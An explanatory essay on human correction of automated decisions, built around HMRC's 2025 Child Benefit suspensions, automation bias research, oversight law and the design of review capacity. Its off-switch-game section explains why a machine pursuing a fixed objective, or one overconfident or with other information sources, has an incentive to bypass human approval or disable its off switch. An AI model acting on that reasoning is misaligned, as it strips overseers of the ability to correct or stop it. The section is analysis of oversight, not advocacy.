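# Human correction of automated decisions, and whether many overseers reduce bias

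## What it means for a person to correct a machine's decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person has the power to change a decision that a machine makes or recommends. Courts rely on it when they set bail, benefits agencies when they check claims, and companies when they let AI systems run code or send messages for them. A decision counts as automated whether the machine makes it outright or recommends it to a person who then makes it formally. The person assigned to review the decision is called the overseer. An override occurs when the overseer replaces or blocks the machine's decision in a particular case.

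A British benefits case from 2025 shows how these parts work together. Child Benefit is a weekly payment that goes to about 6.9 million families, and parents who move abroad generally lose it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, had no reliable way of knowing who had left, so it sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. HMRC staff then opened enquiries, immediately suspended the payments and asked the claimants for proof that they lived in the UK. By October they had done this to 23,794 people. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, investigated and reported in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that 59% of them, about 14,000 claimants,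 had been eligible all along. Another 38% were ineligible, and the remaining enquiries were still open in April 2026.

A person could end up among the 14,000 by flying out of Northern Ireland, returning through the Republic of Ireland and crossing the land border home, because the passenger records then showed a departure but no return.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making in any of this. A member of staff made each suspension by hand, with guidance and some room for individual circumstances, so the flag was formally a recommendation. A good test of whether a machine's output is a recommendation or a decision is whether it takes effect when the overseer does nothing. If it does, it is a decision already being carried out, and the overseer can only interrupt or undo it.

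The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefit called Universal Credit, describes its new system as a recommender. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a model that picks claims for review, while staff decide every case. Even a recommendation burdens the claimant, though. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the scheme, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error, so about four in five people go through a review that finds none. HMRC's claimants fared worse, because HMRC suspended their benefit when it opened an enquiry, and anyone who didn't answer the letter within a month could lose the benefit altogether.

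### Four powers of correction

"A human can correct it" covers at least four different powers, and HMRC used all of them at one time or another.

The earliest form of correction is the power to approve a decision before it takes effect. In a 2024 HMRC pilot, experienced staff looked up each flagged claimant in the payroll tax system, PAYE, before opening an enquiry. They dropped the case if the person was plainly still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. That autumn, HMRC ran a simplified check and cleared 5,327 of the people it had already suspended, about 22% of the total. The simplified check was more lenient, so some of them might have failed the original. Even so, it seems that looking them up beforehand would have avoided most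 of the harm to this group.

Stopping a process while it runs is a separate power, and it depends on somebody noticing a problem in time. HMRC realised around the middle of October that something was wrong, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It did not stop until the end of the month. The halt protected people whom HMRC had not yet reached, but it did not restore money to those already without it.

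HMRC reversed the decisions against them by reinstating and backdating payments. It also let people confirm their residence by telephone and offered compensation for proven loss or distress. By mid-November it had finished 76% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour. Reversal can restore money, but it cannot undo the weeks a family went without it. In other settings, such as after a night in jail or the deletion of a database, there may be little to restore.

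Finally, someone can change the system itself. From March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before any suspension, restored the payroll check to the start of the process, added ferry and rail records, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Of the four powers, only this one helps the next traveller from Belfast without her having to complain. But changing the system can also do damage, as it did when a workshop of operational and policy staff agreed in May 2025 to remove the payroll check, with no senior official responsible for approving the change.

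These powers usually belong to different people, who are commonly described by their position relative to a "loop". A human *in* the loop approves each decision, as HMRC's case staff did. A human *on* the loop watches a process that runs without waiting for approval, and intervenes when it goes wrong. A manager who monitors the volume of complaints and can halt new cases comes close to this. A human *over* the loop sets the goals and reviews the overall results, and so mainly holds the power to redesign. Reversal doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, since it often falls to an appeals officer who had no part in the original decision.

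Labels such as "human in the loop" describe a person's position in the process, not whether that person knows enough to be useful. HMRC had a human in the loop for all 23,794 suspensions.

### Why a person could improve a decision, or spoil it

What the overseer knows that the machine does not is the heart of a simple model from research on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, set it out for bail, sentencing and parole, where courts use statistical tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. Call the true outcome Y. The machine predicts Y from recorded facts X, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has X too. But the judge also has U, the relevant facts that never reach the machine's data (remorse, say, or a gang tattoo), and is exposed to noise, ε: cues that seem to matter and do not, like the defendant's manner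 or the judge's own tiredness. In symbols:

- machine's prediction = f(X)
- person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The letter f stands for the way a statistical tool turns information into a forecast, and g stands for the way a person does. The tool applies the same f to every case, but a person's g may change between morning and afternoon.

The case for letting a person correct the machine rests on U, the unrecorded facts. If these facts are informative, a person who uses them well can beat a machine that lacks them. The case against rests on ε and the unsteadiness of g, since a person who departs from a sound prediction because of an irrelevant cue makes the decision worse. The same judge can make both kinds of correction, even on the same day.

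U can be as simple as a computer record. For HMRC's travel match, it included the payroll record, which was held in another of HMRC's own systems. Experienced staff in the pilot had that record in front of them, but the temporary staff did not, so even the conscientious ones had little information to correct the match with.

When a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and all mistakes are equally serious, an overseer's overrides help only if more than half of them fall on cases the machine got wrong. This is harder when the machine is more accurate. Suppose a machine gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an overseer overrides 20 of the 100 decisions. If she picks those 20 no better than at random, she will on average fix 4 errors and spoil 16 correct decisions, and accuracy will fall from 80% to 68%. If she has good enough extra information that 15 of her 20 overrides land on errors, accuracy will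 rise to 90%.

Some evidence suggests that noise can outweigh U. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict what judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. In simulation, the model's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own. The model probably kept the judges' general policy but removed their inconsistency from case to case, which had been doing more harm than good. This doesn't show that replacing every judge would be an improvement, because some may use U well even if the average judge does not.

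A disagreement between a person and a machine doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong, because the final decision may properly rest on things other than the forecast. A sentencing judge can accept the machine's estimate that a defendant is low risk and still think the crime deserves prison.

### Systematic bias and random error

Errors also differ in whether they consistently fall in one direction. Suppose four claimants were each abroad for 10 weeks, and a rule flags anyone who was abroad for more than 12. Two assessors estimate the absences, and each is wrong by 3 weeks every time.

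| Claimant | True weeks abroad | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Wrongly flagged | | 2 | 4 |

Assessor A makes random errors, which vary from case to case in no consistent direction and average out to zero. Assessor B has a systematic bias of plus 3 weeks, which will not average out over more cases of the same kind. If B adds the 3 weeks only for people from one region, the bias affects a particular group, which is what people usually mean when they call a decision system biased. A's errors also harm people, including claimants 2 and 4.

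The airline records contained something like both. A cancelled trip could mislead in either direction, since an outbound flight not taken makes a resident look absent and a return flight not taken makes an emigrant look present. The lack of records for land border crossings only made people seem to have been away longer, particularly residents of Northern Ireland. If several overseers had consulted these records, they would have tended to make the same mistake about the same people. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, and they matter a great deal to any plan to cancel one reviewer's bias with another's.

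### From Fitts's list to automation bias

Engineers and psychologists were dividing work between people and machines long before benefits offices began automating decisions. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at", as The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. Dividing work this way is appealing because if each does the tasks it is better at, the combination should outperform either alone.

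Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms, explained why people often fail to correct automated systems as intended. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this takes away the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Until then the operator has to watch, and Bainbridge cited earlier experiments on attention which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. If the computer is there because it makes these decisions better than people do, it is also unclear by what standard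 the operator should check them. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". She accepted that people would stay involved, and wanted designers to support their skills and motivation instead of just handing out tasks from a list.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues then measured how well people monitor machines. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's instructions, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, without weighing evidence to the contrary. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either despite contradictory information or without checking the other information available.

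Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

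Blind faith in the aid does not explain very well why the students followed its mistakes, because they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The published abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid gave no prompt. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 in the NASA report, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong. A machine can therefore help on balance even when automation bias is present, but people can't be assumed to catch its remaining mistakes.

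Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported a simulator trial with professional pilots rather than students. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said on a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

People can also err by rejecting a machine's advice even where following it would give better results, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She attributed this to the importance of skill to the workers, and they may have been right that they needed the practice. A 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, gives a cleaner example. People who received an algorithm's forecasts of reoffending predicted better than people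 without them but clearly worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to copy its forecasts.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. In the example of the 100 cases, an overseer who always follows the machine gets 80 right, because they leave its 20 errors and its 80 correct decisions unchanged. An overseer who always rejects the machine's decision fixes all 20 errors but gets the other 80 cases wrong. Warning overseers to be more suspicious makes them reject more decisions, which helps only if they can tell which cases deserve suspicion.

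People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do, and their views fall into four broad groups. Some think a person should have the final say, because people can take account of what the data leave out and can answer for the result. Some laws already require human review for such reasons. Others think human review gives false security, because overseers miss the errors they are there to catch and then take the blame for them. A third group would let the machine decide the cases it handles reliably and pass the rest to a person. A fourth would replace the single overseer or algorithm with many, hoping that their separate errors cancel out.

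## The case for giving a person the final say

People can want a human to have the final say even if they accept that machines are more accurate on average. For example, they can accept that a statistical tool forecasts reoffending better than most judges do and still want a judge to decide bail. They give four reasons. A person may know facts that the machine lacks. Someone has to be accountable for the decision. An institution owes the people it judges a hearing before another person. And if designers give a machine the wrong objective, someone must be able to intervene to limit the damage.

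The arguments about missing facts and wrong objectives depend on results, so they weaken if people are bad at correcting machines. The arguments about responsibility and a hearing concern what institutions owe people, so they could hold even if the person made slightly worse decisions than the machine.

### Facts that never reach the data

HMRC's experienced staff improved on the travel match because they could see payroll records that it didn't include, but HMRC could also have added those records to the match. The case for giving a person the final say is stronger when that person knows relevant facts that nobody thought to record.

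Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains why such facts matter so much in public services. Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers apply general policies to particular people. They need fixed rules to treat everyone alike and discretion to respond to each person's circumstances, but more of one means less of the other. An algorithm is at the rule-bound extreme because it applies the same rule to every case, including those its designers did not anticipate.

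An official can recognise a good excuse that the programmers of an automated system did not foresee. Suppose a benefits office's software cuts payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses both because her child is in hospital. A programmer can add an exception for hospital stays, but it won't help the next claimant, who misses his appointments because a flood has closed the road.

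Some evidence suggests that staff do this in practice. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers in one American county decide which families to investigate. Staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Most of the other research Green discusses is discouraging, though, and discretion also allows an official to accept an unusual excuse only from people she likes.

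### Someone to answer for the decision

The judiciary of England and Wales has adopted the argument from responsibility. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports a position statement by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for artificial intelligence. Under the statement, judges may use AI tools, but the tools must not determine the outcome of a case. The judge must review, verify and approve every output, and remains fully accountable.

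Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he took full personal responsibility for the text, and that he had already known the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. That responsibility was meaningful because he could check the work. A judge who signs a forecast she cannot check can take the blame for it without having controlled it.

When no named person is responsible for an automated decision, the company that wrote the software, the company that supplied the data, and the agency that chose the threshold can each blame the others. If an official has to sign the decision, the person it harms knows whom to question, and the official has a reason to be careful.

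But accountability doesn't require a person to approve every case. A car maker can be liable for faulty brakes without approving each use of them. HMRC staff made every suspension by hand, yet no senior official had to answer for dropping the payroll check. Holding someone responsible for a system's design may protect more people than holding someone responsible for a single output.

### A hearing by a person

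Automated decisions can also deny people a fair procedure. As Green notes, the people affected often receive no notice and have no real way to inspect or challenge the result. A hearing lets a claimant dispute the facts or argue that a rule shouldn't apply to her, and it obliges an official to listen and give reasons. If a court detains a defendant because people with similar records often reoffend, he may reply that his life has changed since the events in his record. Even an accurate forecast built from that record can't take his reply into account.

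Green cites Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, but also Huq, who thinks a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. Studies have found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

Those feelings may not last. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects the public to accept AI-made decisions in time, according to Legal Cheek. Familiarity could overcome the objection that machines feel cold, but it won't help with the objection that nobody will listen to an argument. A right to a hearing on appeal would answer much of that second objection without requiring a person to make the original decision.

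### The off-switch game

The argument about mistaken objectives is the most general, because it applies even to a machine with excellent data. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine built to pursue a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

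Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. (U here means value, not the unrecorded facts of the earlier model of judges.) The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know U and has only probabilities for it. It can do one of three things:

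- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0

If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, in each possible case. A robot that doesn't wait must choose once for all the cases together, and can do no better than the larger of the average of U and 0. Writing E for the average over the robot's probabilities:

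E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side can't be smaller, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's veto gives the robot useful information about U, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

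Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks every harmful action. Now suppose that the judge errs with probability e, whichever kind of case she faces. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring yields:

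0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring to the judge yields more than the 2 the robot would get by ignoring her only if her error rate, e, is below 0.4. If she errs a fifth of the time, she is still worth consulting, since deferring yields 4. If she errs half the time, deferring yields 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot's action is harmful. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, the veto helps only if the person errs less often than the machine. This is equivalent to the earlier rule about overrides, because when her error rate is below 0.4, more than half of her vetoes block harmful actions.

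The case for a veto is much stronger when the machine's rare mistakes are very harmful. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, while deferring to a person with error rate e has an expected value of 9 − 14e. The veto therefore improves the expected result if the person errs less than about 36% of the time, more than three times the machine's error rate. At an error rate of 30%, about four in five vetoes would block a good action, but the harm prevented by the rest would outweigh the lost benefits.

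### Fallible people and overconfident machines

These results depend on the person being reasonably good at using the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler can't tell whether anything is wrong with the driving.

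To study less extreme cases, they assumed that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In their model, the probability that the human allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 almost half the time, one worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, and one worth 25 or −25 only about 8% of the time. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

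Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × P

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value, U, rises, and P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowing something about U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, interrupted it with probability P. Waiting is worthwhile only if the benefit is larger than the loss. If her choices have nothing to do with U, S is zero and waiting is never an improvement.

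The assumption that people's mistakes are low-stakes is too optimistic. The professional pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning made a high-stakes error. People misled by a machine may be least reliable in the cases that matter most.

An overconfident machine can also undermine correction. In the earlier example, the action is good with probability 0.6, and deferring to a judge who errs a fifth of the time raises the expected result from 2 to 4. But if the machine wrongly puts the probability at 0.99, it estimates that acting at once yields 9.8 and deferring yields only 7.9, so it bypasses the judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

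Designers want a machine whose uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, not one that is as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty gives it a stronger incentive to wait for a person's decision but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

Researchers disagree about how the model should represent irrational people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a formal game of incomplete information, in which chance picks U and only the human learns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises a reformulation of this kind for representing an irrational person as someone who tries to make herself worse off, when most people who make mistakes aren't trying to do that.

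In the original model, the robot can also learn about U only from the human's veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can from those sources, and then decide for itself.

A larger limitation for courts and benefits offices is that the human in the basic game knows U. This is plausible when U depends on her own preferences, such as whether she wants an assistant to send an email. But a judge setting bail doesn't know whether the defendant will return to court, and the machine may have better information about that. The off-switch game therefore supports letting people correct a machine's goals much more strongly than it supports letting them correct its forecasts.

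### How governments wrote the view into law

Lawmakers had mostly settled on human oversight without waiting for evidence about whether people or algorithms make more mistakes. Green collected 41 documents from around the world on the oversight of algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the main principle each relied on.

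Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Some prohibit such decisions by default, as in Kenya and South Africa, and others allow them but protect the people affected, as in Brazil. Twelve explicitly give people the right to have a human intervene after the decision.

Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to have the final say on federal decisions likely to have a high impact. All ten documents about the American risk tools belong to this group. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, told staff to use their professional judgment and override the tool's score where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed such scores in sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them.

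The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human input, to rule out an official who approves everything. None defines the word precisely. Between them, they suggest that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green thinks all three approaches fail because people can't do what the policies require.

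Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the most influential restriction on "solely" automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that other legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

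Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a member of staff makes the final decision. For this reason, regulators insist that rubber-stamping the automated result doesn't count. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, still describes Article 22 as the governing rule and notes that European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

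**The EU AI Act.** Article 14 of this later law covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, even when a person makes the final decision. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to DLA Piper, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties is sensible because a developer can provide a way to override the system but can't ensure that overseers have time to use it.

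These duties are not yet binding. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which ministers have brought into force in stages. The Act keeps tight restrictions on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It permits most others if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law now puts more emphasis on letting a person reconsider a decision than on having a person make it. The Act treats a decision as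 solely automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement, so adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt it from the rules.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same point in September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports the committee's view that having a human in the loop is not enough, and that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach an objective view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. HMRC's temporary staff would have struggled to meet these requirements.

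The US military's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than giving a person the final say. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, as long as they pass senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need. People can exercise the required judgment by deciding when, where and how to use the weapon, without approving each shot.

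The current text dates from January 2023 but may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

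Military doctrine has begun to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting principles approved in April 2026 envision AI starting actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

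The government and its suppliers also disagree about who should be able to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons, while the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. The dispute went to court, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) recounts. In his memorandum of 5 June, Trump sides with the Pentagon and tells agencies to ensure through contract terms that no company can disable an AI system on which national security relies.

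## How to build a system that a person can stop and correct

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it leaves most of the design to the organisations that build and use them. These organisations often start from mistaken ideas about what a reviewer can do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes twelve such ideas in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

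Two of these assumptions are about the machine. Designers assume that it will meet only the conditions they planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Seven are about people and machines working together. Designers assume that a machine's advice doesn't sway the reviewer, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, that the supervisor has the authority to disagree, and that the supervisor has the controls to act on that disagreement. They also assume that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a faulty system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are in a fit state to do it, and have the right motives.

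The EDPS illustrates these mistakes mainly with cases in which oversight failed. Such cases show that an arrangement was bad, but not that a different one would have worked. Much of the advice on designing oversight has the same problem, because researchers have proposed far more than they have tested.

Designers should accept from the start that oversight can't make up for a faulty system, and that some systems aren't worth overseeing. For example, the EDPS would reject software that claims to read job applicants' emotions rather than add a reviewer to it.

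### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects. Investigators can then trace a bad outcome back to someone who could have prevented it.

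HMRC's travel match failed on tracking because the suspensions were based on gaps in the flight records, whether or not a family had moved abroad. Having staff make each suspension by hand did not fix the problem. The match also failed on tracing because no senior official was responsible for dropping the payroll check.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger's arm responds to the right reason without anyone's approval. Giving a machine a missing fact can improve tracking more than adding a reviewer who also lacks it. But the two conditions come from philosophical argument, and a designer can't use them to determine how much responsiveness or understanding is enough.

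### Sorting the decisions and choosing a control

A designer can start by sorting the system's decisions by how much harm a wrong one does, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time a person has to step in. These factors largely determine which kind of control can work.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Time to step in | Control | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a family's benefit | Serious, hard to repair | Weeks | Approval beforehand | Keep paying |
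| Recover a small overpayment from future payments | Moderate, refundable | Weeks | Delay in which someone can veto it | Go ahead |
| Steer a driverless car | Possibly fatal | Seconds | Live monitoring with a stop | Slow down and pull over |
| Ask a claimant for proof of address | Small | Days or more | Complaint or appeal afterwards | Send the letter |

Approval beforehand gives the strongest protection, but a reviewer has to spend time on every case. A delay takes less time, because the system announces what it will do and a person has to act only to prevent it. The month's notice that HMRC now gives before a suspension works roughly this way. But silence then counts as consent, and a claimant may be silent because the letter went to an old address.

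Live monitoring suits processes that are too fast or continuous for anyone to approve each step. It can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until the harm is done

At 60 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in three seconds, so a safety driver who needs that long to look up, understand the situation and brake can't save a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her distraction and, as the European Union paper recounts, also found that Uber had done too little to detect and prevent it.

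An appeal afterwards is enough on its own only when the harm is small or easy to undo. It is still worth having alongside the other controls, since some errors will get past them.

Different people can also apply different controls to the same system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study results over a longer period and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the legal and contractual rules. The radiologist may correct every bad report she sees, but someone needs access to hundreds of reports to notice that the software has become less accurate since last year.

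### How many cases a reviewer can check

Requiring a person to approve every decision often takes more staff time than is available. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 10,000 claims a month, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take about 3,333 hours, which requires 21 reviewers working 160 hours a month each. If the agency has only five reviewers, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each claim.

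If an organisation doesn't decide which cases deserve a proper look, reviewers who are short of time will have to decide for themselves. In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marking of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started by regrading the answers themselves, then concluded that they could never finish that way. They talked about checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or none, those of students who had narrowly failed, or those that were easiest or most fun to check. It is sensible to concentrate on students who narrowly failed, but not on the answers that are most fun to check.

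The benefits agency could reserve prior approval for payment cut-offs. Suppose that 1,500 of the 10,000 flags would stop a payment and the other 8,500 would only lead to a letter asking for information. The five reviewers could then divide their time like this:

| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject payment cut-offs | 1,500 | 20 | 500 |
| Hear appeals and complaints | 500 | 20 | 167 |
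| Check a random sample of the letters | 400 | 20 | 133 |
| Total | 2,400 | | 800 |

The reviewers now see fewer than a quarter of the flagged claims, but they have time to check each one properly, and nobody loses a payment unless a reviewer has checked the claim. Claims are sorted by how a flag would affect the claimant. Letting the software refer cases it can't easily classify to a reviewer is a separate idea, with its own evidence.

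This plan has little slack. If holidays and training take up a quarter of the reviewers' time, they can check only 1,800 claims, leaving room for just 300 appeals and sampled letters. If cut-offs rise above 2,400 a month, even reviewers who do nothing else will fall behind. A second, independent check of every cut-off would add 500 hours and exceed the budget.

The random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the letters are mistaken. If 5% of the 400 are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. But a group that makes up 2% of claimants would contribute only about eight letters, too few to show whether the software treats it unfairly. The European Union paper recommends making sure samples cover different groups, and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect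 and does nothing for people whose cases weren't picked.

### What the overseer sees

A reviewer who has 20 minutes for a case can examine the evidence and record a view before seeing the machine's recommendation, an approach researchers have tested. If she has only 4.8 minutes, she will probably need the recommendation just to know where to look.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A clear screen helps the overseer notice a signal, and training helps them interpret it. Neither can make up for missing information, such as the payroll data that HMRC's temporary staff lacked.

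A confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, if about nine in ten cases scored at 90% turn out to be right. One participant in the grading workshops wanted to start with the answers on which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". But a confidence score won't reveal a gap in the data. A missing return flight looks the same whether a family emigrated or drove home from Dublin, so a system with only flight records will give both families the same score.

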